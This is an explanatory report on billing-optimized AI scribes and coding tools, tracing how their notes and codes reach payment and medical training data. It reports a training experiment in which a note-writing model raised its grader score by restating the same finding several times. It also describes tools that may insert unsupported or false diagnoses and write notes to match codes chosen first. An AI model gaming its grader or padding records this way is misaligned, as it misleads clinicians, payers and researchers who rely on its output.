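# AI documentation tools optimized for billing and their effect on medical training data

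## From clinic visit to bill to training data

Clinical documentation is the written account of a patient's symptoms, examination findings, test results, diagnoses and treatment. Clinicians keep it in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that also holds the patient's orders and codes. This file guides care, and in the United States insurers also pay doctors and hospitals largely according to what it contains. In the past few years, staff have begun using two kinds of artificial intelligence to help produce it. An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Coding AI scans notes, test results and problem lists and proposes billing codes or extra diagnoses.

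Both can save staff time and raise income, and vendors increasingly promote the increase in income. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes and payment, cite a July 2025 funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare promoted its scribe's effect on revenue. Earlier marketing had focused on saving doctors time. Researchers and companies reuse the same notes and codes to train and test medical AI, so a tool that hospitals buy for its effect on bills may also affect what later models learn. How that could happen depends on the path a record takes, most of which can be shown with one invented patient.

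### A birth, a blood test and a note

A woman gives birth vaginally in a US hospital. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, was 12.0 grams per decilitre (g/dL) before the birth and is 9.5 the next morning, a fall of about a fifth. She has no symptoms and receives no transfusion.

Her doctor could record these facts in different ways. The doctor could write that her haemoglobin fell from 12.0 to 9.5 after delivery and that she feels well, or "acute blood loss anemia, no symptoms, will monitor". Both describe the same woman on the same morning, but only the second contains a diagnosis.

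When a clinician uses an ambient scribe, software writes the first draft of the note. A microphone on a phone or desktop computer picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a structured note with the usual headings for history, findings, assessment and plan. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, which makes it the clinician's note.

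Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, observed clinicians using ambient scribes in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. Clinicians greeted the patient, asked for consent, started the recording and mostly stopped typing. Afterwards they checked and corrected the output. Those using a stand-alone product then copied the text into the record by hand, while the integrated product was built into the EHR.

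An AI scribe's draft can contain only what the microphone picked up and whatever the model adds, which matters to anyone who later uses the note as data. ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), an evidence review that the US health department prepared for an advisory committee on physician payment, points out that clinicians often write down things they saw or felt during an examination but never said aloud. A scribe misses these unless the clinician says them. The review also lists false statements with no basis in the conversation among the errors, and reports that accuracy may drop when visits are long, complex or have several speakers.

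Some tools may not store the recording or transcript of a visit, according to the US Government Accountability Office's briefing *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). That limits how far a hospital can check a note against what people said. In the invented case, a researcher who came across "acute blood loss anemia" two years later might be unable to find out whether the doctor said those words at the bedside or the software supplied them and the doctor left them in.

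### From note to code

After the woman goes home, a medical coder reads her record and translates it into standard codes. Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Code D62 is acute posthemorrhagic anemia, or anemia from recent blood loss. *ICD-Code D62*, a patient page on the German government's health portal, explains that the blood has too little hemoglobin because of heavy bleeding.

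Under US coding rules, a coder who sees hemoglobin fall from 12.0 to 9.5 in the laboratory results may not assign D62, the code for acute posthemorrhagic anemia, unless a clinician has documented the condition. Small differences in wording can also change the code. RapidClaims' *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, an entry in a coding vendor's online code book, shows that "blood loss anemia" without "acute" or other detail belongs under D50.0, which covers iron deficiency from chronic blood loss.

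Hospitals worked on this wording long before generative AI. They employ documentation specialists who look for conditions that the chart suggests but does not name, and ask the doctor to clarify. They also set up pop-up reminders in the EHR. Dai and colleagues, for example, describe alerts that prompt clinicians to add diagnoses that raise risk scores. They also note that under-documentation is common because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions or details that coding rules require. So an added diagnosis may well be a true one that would otherwise have been missed.

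Established coding AI, which GAO describes as already in widespread use, analyses the record and suggests codes for a human coder to accept or reject. Newer products can assign codes with no coder involved. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, describes how AI scribes and coding software work in combination. The scribe makes the record longer and more specific, and the coding software then scans it, along with laboratory results and problem lists, for further billable diagnoses.

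For the woman in the example, a coding tool could match the two haemoglobin values to the phrase in the note and propose D62. If the phrase were missing, a tool built to find such gaps could prompt the doctor to consider adding it. ASPE's review describes some scribes that skip a stage and fill in diagnosis and billing codes directly from the transcript.

Hospitals stress that people remain in charge. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that clinicians determine the level of care and that human validation of codes "remains essential". That rule does not settle how closely a tired doctor or a coder with a long queue examines each suggestion.

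### From code to payment

Suppose the woman has commercial insurance that pays hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of hospital stay with a single price. The hospital's software uses the codes for each stay to assign it a DRG, and the payment is roughly the hospital's base rate multiplied by the DRG's weight. Many conditions have several tiers, and the secondary diagnoses determine which one applies. A secondary diagnosis on the official list of complications or comorbidities (CCs) moves the stay up, and one on the list of major complications or comorbidities (MCCs) moves it up further.

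Training slides for coders on Speaker Deck give the tiers for a vaginal birth without sterilization or a surgical procedure on the womb. DRG 807 is the tier with no complication, 806 the tier with a CC and 805 the tier with an MCC. D62 counts as a CC, as the RapidClaims entry shows. Without D62 the woman's stay falls in DRG 807, and with it in DRG 806. One code is enough. Insurers pay more for the higher tier because patients with complications usually need more care, and on average that is reasonable. In her case the staff did the same work either way. (Whether a fall like hers deserves the code at all is a matter of dispute.)

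The hospital then sends the insurer a claim, which lists her diagnosis and procedure codes, the DRG, the dates and the charges. Her note stays in the EHR unless the insurer asks for it.

For a clinic visit, a clinician bills an evaluation and management (E/M) code, and its level, usually 1 to 5, depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Each code carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), which measure the clinician's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance. Payers multiply the RVUs by a dollar amount to calculate the payment. A doctor who sees a patient about a cough and also reviews the patient's diabetes and changes a drug may qualify for a higher level, but only if the note shows the additional work. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with health systems,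 insurers and developers, describes the resulting incentive for clinicians to document as completely as possible. The extra payment for a higher level goes directly to the clinician or the health system.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. The government pays them a sum per member instead of a fee per service. It adjusts that sum by a yearly risk score, which rises with the member's age and with certain recorded diagnoses, grouped into Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCCs). For example, if a plan receives $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1.0, it receives about $1,200 for a member with a score of 1.2. Plans therefore earn more when a member's list of chronic illnesses is long and complete, whether or not those illnesses were treated at a particular visit. Dai and colleagues add that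 the gain goes to the plan first, and that doctors share in it only if their contract says so.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) cites a 2025 estimate by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. Upcoding means billing for more severe illness or a higher level of service than the patient's condition and care support. The AHA represents hospitals, which have an interest in blaming insurers, just as Blue Cross had an interest in blaming hospitals in its analysis.

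The value of a code thus depends on who is paying. D62 moves a hospital stay into a better-paid tier, but HCC Buddy's *Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, a reference page for coders, shows that the code belongs to no HCC, so it would add nothing to a Medicare Advantage risk score. A documentation tool tuned to hospital payment would therefore have a reason to look for D62 that a tool tuned to risk scores would lack.

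Outside the United States, documentation often has less effect on payment. Dai and colleagues note that England's National Health Service also adjusts some payments, for instance in primary care, based on coded diagnoses or activity, but that the sums and the scope for scribes to shift them may be smaller. The English clinics that Cresswell and colleagues observed used much the same kind of scribe as American ones, so clinics can use the technology without the same billing incentive.

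### How far the tools had spread by 2026

The available adoption figures look contradictory because they count different things. The broadest count of hospitals comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), which used records from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor. Of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic in June 2025, 1,744 (62.6%) belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient tool or was installing one. That is about 27% of the 6,561 hospitals the study identified nationally, without counting adopters that use other vendors' systems. The measure is generous in one respect, because it includes hospitals whose health system had started only at other sites.

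*Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reported in March on a survey of 120 US health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. Of these systems, 68% had adopted ambient scribes, 43% had adopted tools that look for gaps in documentation, and 36% had adopted AI coding. Scribes are close to universal among large health systems; PHTI cites a survey in which every respondent had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

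Individual doctors report much lower use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,692 physicians in January and February, found that 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. This can be consistent with adoption by 68% of health systems, because a system counts as an adopter once some of its clinicians have a licence. The doctors' figure is probably the better guide to the share of notes produced with the software's help, though it combines notes and codes and does not measure how often each doctor uses the tool.

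Widespread use of generative AI in hospitals is recent. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had any generative AI in their EHR, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Medical datasets that stop before about 2023 should therefore contain few notes drafted by generative AI. Datasets from 2025 onwards will contain many, spread unevenly across hospitals. After adjusting for other differences, the Epic study estimated adoption at 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones.

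### From claim to dataset

Insurers, hospitals and public agencies keep claims and records for years, and researchers obtain copies with the names removed. The Blue Cross analysis reused claims in this way. Wennberg and colleagues counted a maternity stay as "postpartum anemia" if D62 appeared on the claim, and as a transfusion if any of a short list of procedure and revenue codes appeared. The row for the woman in the example would show a vaginal delivery, DRG 806, postpartum anemia and no transfusion. A table built from claims alone usually has no column for her readings of 12.0 and 9.5, or for how she felt. If her doctor had chosen the plainer sentence, the row would show DRG 807 and no postpartum anemia.

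Datasets taken directly from hospital EHRs keep more detail, often including laboratory values and the text of notes, so a careful researcher could find the fall in haemoglobin and reassess it. Doing that for many thousands of patients takes work, and the code is easier to use because it is already in its own column.

Payment can shape billing codes even where no AI is involved. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) compared hospital stays of the same people before and after they turned 65. Coding intensity, meaning how severe or complex the billed codes make patients look, was higher once Medicare was paying. Some of the difference may come from people getting sicker as they age, but the result is still a reason not to treat codes as a neutral measure of illness.

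Developers of medical AI use these records in several ways, one of which is to train predictive models. These models estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis or readmission, and most US hospitals now run at least one inside the EHR. To train one, developers need records of past patients, each with a label that gives the correct answer for that patient, and diagnosis codes are the easiest labels to obtain. In a model meant to predict anaemia after childbirth, the woman would be a positive example if her record carried D62 and a negative one if it did not, even though her blood would be the same in either case.

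Developers train language models on clinical text, including visit notes, so that the models can summarize charts, answer questions or draft new notes. ASPE's review describes AI scribes as relying on algorithms that learned from past transcripts and the structured notes that went with them. In such a collection, the woman's morning would appear as a short conversation paired with a finished note. If the note contains "acute blood loss anemia", the pair is an example of turning that conversation into that diagnosis.

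Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often take their reference answers from charts as well. A test might supply a patient's results, ask for the diagnoses, and score the model against the discharge codes, which serve as the ground truth. If a patient had haemoglobin readings of 12.0 and 9.5, no symptoms and no transfusion, a model that left anaemia off its list would lose a mark if the chart carried the anaemia code D62. The same answer would be scored as correct if the chart had the plainer note without that code.

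## What it means to optimize documentation for billing

A later reader of the woman's note may be unable to tell who supplied the words "acute blood loss anemia". Billing can be part of the reason the words are there.

A documentation tool is optimized for billing when payment is part of the reason it writes certain words or proposes certain codes. One test is whether its output for the same visit would change under different payment rules. If insurers stopped treating D62 (anemia from acute blood loss) as a complication, a tool that only condenses the conversation would draft the same note, but a vendor whose tool searches for complications would drop D62 from the search.

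Higher bills alone do not show that a tool meets this definition, because a fuller note can support a higher visit level even when the software has no billing features. A tool can also meet the definition without upcoding, since software that searched only for well-paid diagnoses might find only real ones.

### From recording the visit to searching the chart

Billing has the least influence on documentation when a scribe simply records more of what people said. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Charles Frazier, the chief medical information officer of Riverside Health in Virginia, gave the example of a doctor who discusses a patient's chronic lung disease and later forgets to document it. The scribe includes it, and the visit may then qualify for a higher billing level. This is not optimization, even if the bill goes up, because payment did not influence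 the scribe's wording.

Prompts for particular wording go a step further. Ambience Healthcare's *Ambience’s compliance-first approach to documentation*, a product page, describes prompts that point out missing support for billed diagnoses before the clinician signs. Abridge's *The right conditions addressed in the visit, not in the back office* describes a display that shows, during the conversation, whether the visit has covered each condition's "MEAT" criteria, coders' shorthand for evidence that the clinician monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated it. Before the visit, the software also uses insurers' files, registries and the patient's history to list conditions that may need attention. A doctor who asks about an old diagnosis because the screen lists it has still had that conversation, so an auditor who compared the recording with the note would find that they agree.

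Other tools show codes beside the draft. Abridge's *Revenue integrity that starts before the chart closes* says that diagnosis and HCC codes appear in real time and that the software calculates the E/M level automatically. athenahealth's *Using ambient AI for documentation and medical billing* describes models that insert the codes into the note itself.

Billing has a stronger influence when the code affects how the software phrases the assessment. Abridge advertises that its software groups medical problems using "language that aligns with appropriate billing codes". In a May press release, Ambience Healthcare (2025) described a model that identifies the diagnosis codes and passes them to the scribe, which then writes the note. Normally a coder derives the code from the note. When the code comes first, the note is no longer independent evidence that the code is right.

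In the strongest form of this optimization, software searches the whole chart after the visit for diagnoses that nobody listed. *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity* (Dashevsky, 2026) describes such tools from a physician's point of view and states that most doctors sign the note and never see the final codes.

Vendors wrote most of these descriptions to sell products. They are good evidence of what the software offers, but they do not show how often clinicians accept a prompt or a suggested phrase.

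### Billing pressure without a revenue target

None of this requires a model trained to raise revenue. Brendan Fortuner, Ambience's head of engineering, gave a rare public account of a vendor's training objective on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*. Ambience trained its diagnosis-coding model with reinforcement fine-tuning, an OpenAI service in which a grader scores the model's answers and training favours the higher-scoring ones. The model read the transcript of a visit and proposed codes. The grader checked them against a reference list and calculated an F1 score:

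F1 = 2 × correct codes ÷ (codes proposed + codes on the reference list)

The formula contains no dollar amounts, so the model is penalized equally for missing a low-paying code and a high-paying one. Ambience also assembled panels of clinicians and professional coding auditors to measure how well people do the task. The panels agreed with each other at an F1 of only about 80–85%. Doctors working alone scored about 45%, and the tuned model scored 12 percentage points higher than they did.

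Even so, F1 somewhat encourages speculative codes. Suppose the reference list has five codes and the model proposes three, all correct. Its score is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A fourth code would raise the score to 0.89 if right and lower it to 0.67 if wrong, so adding it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds 37.5%. In general, the break-even chance is half the current score. For a model scoring about 0.57, it is below 30%, so a code that is more likely wrong than right can still raise the expected score. This follows from the arithmetic of F1, and Fortuner did not report it as a fault of the coding model.

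He did report a related problem in a separate experiment, which trained a model to write the physical examination section of notes. A language model graded the output, and the model being trained raised its score by stating the same finding in several ways, so the engineers added a penalty for redundancy. Training can therefore lengthen notes even when the target doesn't include revenue.

Payment can also influence a product through the instructions it receives. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reported that Abridge's drafting engine takes in "revenue cycle guidelines" along with past visits and clinicians' preferences. A hospital's revenue cycle runs from registering a patient to collecting payment. Shiv Rao, Abridge's chief executive, said on *Becker's Podcast* (2025) that the engine's output has to satisfy revenue-cycle staff as well as clinicians and patients.

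Hospitals add to the pressure to optimize for billing when they choose between products. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, by Frost, Collier and colleagues, describes how McLeod Health, a hospital group in the Carolinas, compared four scribes. Three doctors acted out 15 visits scripted with a revenue-cycle expert. A panel of 25 people, including revenue-cycle staff, then ranked the notes on accuracy, billing quality and readability without knowing which vendor had produced them. The two best-ranked vendors had to include coding support in their demonstrations. Billing quality therefore counted in the purchase, though this does not show that it decided the winner.

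Competition may strengthen that pressure. Dai and colleagues note that the doctors' network Doximity now gives away a scribe, which pushes other vendors to compete on features beyond transcription, such as support for higher-complexity codes. Clinicians want some of these features too. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' online discussion and comments, many valued the tools for coding support and for capturing the language that payment rules require, including for HCCs.

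Insurers influence how notes are worded when they refuse or reduce claims. Since October 2025, according to Dai and colleagues, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. That gives hospitals a reason to prefer software whose notes insurers accept without a reduction. On the podcast, Ben Shahshahani, Cleveland Clinic's chief AI officer, suggested comparing coding AI with historical records of which codes insurers had challenged and finally approved. A model judged that way would score well by matching what insurers accept.

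Published accounts show that a drafting engine includes billing guidelines, that buyers consider billing quality when choosing a tool, and that some insurers automatically downcode claims. Vendors may also retune their models after losing a sale, or carry phrases from claims that weren't denied into later versions. Both would be ordinary commercial behaviour, but they remain conjecture, and no vendor has described doing either.

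### What vendors and hospitals say they gain

The figures below come from companies or their customers. Ambience promoted its effect on revenue in its 2025 funding announcement. On its compliance page, it claims a 10% rise in HCC capture and a 62% rise in the use of add-on codes, which clinicians bill on top of a visit. It also reports that audits by AAPC, a professional body for coders, found adequate support in the note for 97% of its diagnosis codes. Such an audit compares the code with the note, so it cannot show whether the patient had the condition. A high score is to be expected when the same product chooses the code and writes the note to match.

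Abridge's *Riverside Health Addresses Clinician Burnout and Sees 11% wRVU Increase* (2025) reports that work RVUs (the part of an RVU that measures the clinician's own effort) rose 11% at Riverside Health, and that HCC diagnoses documented per encounter rose 14%. The share of new patients billed at level 5 went from 8% to 13%. Riverside analysed 157,000 encounters from the 65 clinicians who had used the software longest, out of 200 using it. Abridge states that it did not verify Riverside's figures. Some of the rise may have other causes, because the longest-standing users may have been the keenest and the account gives no figures for clinicians without the tool. Frazier later told Healthcare Brew that the shift in visit levels alone more than covered the cost of the software.

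Ambience's claim of $13,000 per clinician a year comes from a report by the research firm KLAS on St. Luke's Health System in Idaho. Fierce Healthcare's *Ambience delivers strong financial returns for St. Luke’s Health System* divides the $13,049 total into $9,685 from additional HCC diagnoses, $1,907 from higher visit levels and $1,456 from extra patients. Almost nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from recording and coding visits differently. The HCC estimate is based on a before-and-after comparison of 371 clinicians. How much of the HCC money reaches a health system depends on its contracts with Medicare Advantage plans.

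Other customers report different gains. Frost and colleagues projected a gain of $2,629 per provider per month at McLeod, about $31,500 a year, alongside an 8.5% rise in visits by established patients. The pilot also enrolled only physicians already among the most efficient at documentation. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego reported a 3.5% to 6% rise in work RVUs per encounter, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge*.

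None of these figures shows whether the added codes were correct. In March 2025, PHTI judged in *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* that it was too early to draw a conclusion about the tools' effect on coding accuracy.

### The case that fuller notes correct the record

Vendors and many doctors make the serious argument that these gains correct old notes, which were wrong because they left things out. Dashevsky describes a patient with a chronic cough, mildly low sodium and a recently changed diuretic. The doctor manages all three problems but may formally code only one. A scribe can catch such omissions while the doctor still remembers the visit, instead of weeks later.

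Rao told MedCity News (2025), "You get compensated for the care that you document that you deliver." If doctors routinely document less care than they deliver, insurers have been underpaying them, and a rise in billing levels is partly a correction. Allison Oakes, research chief at the data company Trilliant Health, drew that conclusion from her firm's study of rising visit levels. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, she suggested that providers had under-coded because of incomplete notes, poor coding practice or fear of prosecution for false claims.

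The argument matters for training data as well as billing. In a dataset, a patient whose low sodium never reached the problem list looks like a patient with normal sodium. Fortuner pointed out that hospital and insurance coders work from the note, which omits much of the visit, while his company's model works from the transcript. If he is right, a well-made scribe could give researchers better records than they have ever had.

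This case is a strong explanation of why bills might rise honestly, but it depends on the tool correcting errors in both directions. Abridge says its risk-adjustment product never alters or removes existing documentation, which it presents as a safeguard that keeps clinicians in control. But this also means the product can fill gaps and cannot remove a diagnosis that should not be there. Oakes herself said the tools might be "pushing the envelope a little bit" and that it depended on how vendors tuned them. LaPointe (2026) reported in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* that by September 2026 the dispute had settled into opposing camps, with vendors saying they were correcting years of under-documentation and insurers saying the tools were raising costs.

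Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota examined the effects of the incentives in a January 2026 viewpoint in JAMA Health Forum, *Unintended Consequences of Using Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes for Billing*. Neprash summarized the argument in *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, published by NIHCM, which funded the work. Scribes might lower health spending if they reduce burnout and keep clinicians from leaving, but billing features are now so common in these products that she thinks spending may rise instead. Some vendors advertise that their products can maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses.

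Neprash also expects the price of the software to matter. A scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year, and organizations may press clinicians to see more patients to recover that. The St. Luke's figures show why recording more diagnoses is an attractive alternative. Without the HCC gain, the reported benefit there would have been $3,363 per clinician, less than the low end of her annual price range.

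Her most concrete example is a preventive visit that the scribe's note turns into a problem-based one, leaving the patient with an unexpected bill. Ambience advertises that it detects opportunities to use modifier 25, a billing marker that lets a clinician charge for a separate problem dealt with on the same day as another service. Nong and Neprash argued from incentives and product features and did not measure spending. Neprash calls for evidence on whether any increase in spending represents high-value care, upcoding or "something in between".

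### Four kinds of added diagnosis

That middle ground is easier to examine one diagnosis at a time. A diagnosis that appears because of a documentation tool can be:

- true and relevant to care: the patient has the condition, and it affects treatment or follow-up, like the low sodium in Dashevsky's example;
- true but trivial: the patient has the condition, but no decision depends on it;
- unsupported by the chart: the record lacks the evidence needed to establish the condition, which the patient may or may not have;
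- false: the patient does not have the condition.

The difference between unsupported and false entries matters to anyone auditing records. A reviewer with only the chart can see that evidence is missing, but usually cannot prove that the patient was well. False entries can also sound plausible. In an example from UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a university compliance guide to AI scribes, a patient who is only making conversation mentions being exhausted with the kids lately, and the software may document that the patient "reports fatigue".

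The woman who gave birth is a harder case. The British Society for Haematology's 2020 guideline on iron deficiency in pregnancy defines anaemia after birth as a haemoglobin below 10.0 g/dL, so her reading of 9.5 counts as anaemia. The guideline also recommends offering iron tablets to stable women below the threshold even if they feel well. If her doctor prescribes iron, the diagnosis is true and relevant. If the doctor writes "will monitor" and nothing further happens, the diagnosis looks trivial, although a strict reader of the guideline would say the doctor neglected a relevant condition.

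The words "acute blood loss" also mean that recent bleeding caused the anaemia. The drop in her reading from 12.0 to 9.5 makes that likely. If nobody had repeated the blood test, the diagnosis would be unsupported. If her reading had been 9.5 both when she arrived at the hospital and when she left, she would have been anaemic throughout, and "acute" would be false.

Insurers have applied a stricter standard. TechTarget's article describes the coded condition as a serious one that usually requires transfusion, but the woman did not have a transfusion. Dashevsky reports that a Blue Cross plan audited one hospital system with unusually high rates of coded postpartum anaemia and found that fewer than 20% of those cases met established clinical criteria. The result depends heavily on which criteria the auditors chose. The woman's case would meet a haemoglobin threshold but not a rule that required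 transfusion.

### A correct code in a misleading dataset

Coding rules do not settle the disagreement about criteria. Under the official US guidelines for ICD-10-CM, a clinician's statement that the patient has a condition is enough for a coder to assign the code, whichever clinical criteria the clinician used. A hospital can report an inpatient's secondary diagnosis if, among other grounds, staff evaluated, treated or monitored it. The note "Acute blood loss anemia, no symptoms, will monitor" meets both requirements, so the hospital can bill D62 without breaking the coding rules, even if an insurer later disputes the diagnosis on clinical grounds.

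Researchers need a diagnosis code to mean the same thing for every patient. Suppose two hospitals each deliver 1,000 babies, and 200 of the mothers at each have a haemoglobin below 10.0 g/dL the next morning. Doctors at the first hospital write the diagnosis of acute blood loss anaemia only when they treat it, and 50 women receive its code, D62. At the second hospital, software prompts doctors to write the diagnosis, and 180 women receive the code. All of these codes could pass a coding audit. In the combined data, women at the second hospital appear to have anaemia more than three times as often, although the same number had low haemoglobin at each hospital.

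The distortion can arise even if a tool adds only true and relevant diagnoses. Suppose two conditions are equally common and doctors record each half the time, but only one raises payment. A tool that searches for that condition might increase its recording rate to 95%, while the other's stays at 50%. Each new entry corrects a patient's chart, but in the dataset the condition that raises payment now looks almost twice as common as the other.

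## Evidence from outpatient visits: higher billing levels after AI scribes

Hospitals report gains such as Riverside's 11% rise in work RVUs without a comparison group, so these figures mix the effect of the scribe with the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. In outpatient clinics, some clinicians received a scribe while colleagues in the same organization did not, so researchers can separate these effects by comparing how billing changed in the two groups.

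### A controlled comparison at UCSF

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied outpatient visits at University of California San Francisco (UCSF) Health from January 2023 to the start of April 2025. The health system began offering its attending physicians one of two commercial scribes in August 2023 and widened the offer in March 2024. Physicians chose whether to enrol and when to use the tool, and they did not have to see more patients in return. The analysis covered 1,202,734 visits and 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted a scribe.

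Holmgren and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. If, for example, RVUs per visit rose by 0.10 among adopters and by 0.06 among their colleagues over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the scribe would be the difference, 0.04. This assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel in the weeks before adoption, which supports the assumption. The researchers compared each physician with their own earlier record, removed week-to-week changes that affected all physicians, and adjusted for factors such as the patient's insurer, recorded illnesses and the length of the visit.

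After adopting AI scribes, physicians billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). They also billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (0.86 to 2.75) and saw 0.80 more patients a week (0.05 to 1.56). At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32.35 per RVU, the weekly increase in RVUs adds up to $3,044 a year per physician.

The average gain per visit is small, about $1.30 at that rate. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes of Trilliant Health gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now bills at $130. At those prices, the average would rise by $1.30 if about one visit in 23 moved up a level and the rest stayed the same.

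By a rough estimate, coding still accounts for more than half of the weekly gain of 1.81 RVUs, and the extra visits account for the rest. UCSF's announcement of the study gives the 0.80 extra visits as a 2.8% increase, which implies a baseline of about 29 visits a week. An additional 0.04 RVUs per visit over 29 visits comes to nearly 1.2 RVUs a week. The researchers did not calculate this split, and the confidence interval for the per-visit figure would allow coding to account for anything from a third of the gain to all of it.

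The true change at visits where the scribe was running may be larger than 0.04, because the researchers counted all of an adopter's later visits, including those where the doctor left the tool off. The adjustment for recorded illness could also hide part of the effect. It uses diagnoses from the previous year, so if scribes add diagnoses, adopters' patients look sicker and the model predicts higher bills for them.

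Other weaknesses could bias the estimate in either direction. The data come from one academic health system, and the adopters were volunteers. Comparing physicians with themselves removes lasting differences between keen and reluctant doctors, but any doctors who signed up just as their practices were getting busier would still inflate the scribe's estimated effect. The outcome was total RVUs, which can rise because a doctor performed an extra procedure as well as because the visit level went up.

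Most importantly for the dispute about upcoding, nobody compared the bills with the charts. Holmgren and colleagues say further research should establish whether the added RVUs reflect more services or more accurate coding "rather than upcoding". They found no change in the share of claims that insurers denied, and UCSF said in its announcement that this was a sign the notes met payers' standards. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because insurers decide most claims without reading the note.

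### Two other studies with comparison groups

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) applied a similar method to 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom had received a scribe. UCSF was one of the five, so the results are not fully independent. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, and their estimated revenue from E/M visits rose by $167 a month.

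The researchers could not tell how much of that money came from extra visits and how much from higher billing levels. The extra visits alone could account for all of it. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, and $167 divided among them is roughly $79 each, within the range that Medicare pays for an ordinary mid-level visit. Both figures are uncertain enough that a small coding effect like the one at UCSF could still be present.

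*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a conference draft, gives a much larger estimate. It studies an academic health network that introduced Abridge's scribe in stages. The network did not tell physicians in advance exactly when they would get the scribe, which makes the comparison somewhat closer to an experiment than UCSF's. Work RVUs rose by about 35 per physician per month. The draft gives this as about 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of that average.

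Aslim and colleagues also found five or six more appointments per physician per month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5. They conclude that the additional level 4 and 5 visits reflect care that doctors actually delivered, not an increase in coding intensity, but the draft describes no chart review that could support this. The numbers also don't clearly show a shift towards higher levels. If half of a physician's visits are already at level 4 or 5, six extra visits would include about three at those levels with no change in coding.

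The size of the gain is also hard to account for. A level 5 visit by an established patient carries 2.80 work RVUs, so even six extra visits at that level would add only about 17 of the 35. Procedures or moves from level 4 to level 5 might explain the rest, but the draft does not break down the gain. I would not put much weight on the 20% figure without that breakdown.

### Before and after at six health systems

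The figures that insurers and journalists cite most often for outpatient care have no comparison group. 

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced adopting ambient scribes. The company, whose main customers are hospitals and health systems, compared the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 in 2018 and 2024.

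| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

The rise is large and appears at every system, but most of the period was before these tools were common. UCSF, for comparison, gave its first doctors a scribe in August 2023. Trilliant did not match the figures to each system's start date, and Oakes told Healthcare Innovation that the systems had not all started at the same time. She described the aim as a "broad signal".

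Billing levels were also rising nationally. Earlier work by Trilliant found that the share of physician office visits billed at level 4 for established patients rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, or 6.5 percentage points in five years. At the six systems, the share billed at level 4 or 5 rose 7 to 12 points in six years. The measures differ, so the gap between them is not the effect of scribes, but much of the rise at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

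A change in the coding rules also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Since 2021, doctors have chosen the billing level by the complexity of their decisions or the total time spent, with less emphasis on how much history and examination they write down. Trilliant acknowledges the change and kept its categories consistent when the lowest code for new patients disappeared, but it did not estimate how much of the rise the new rules caused.

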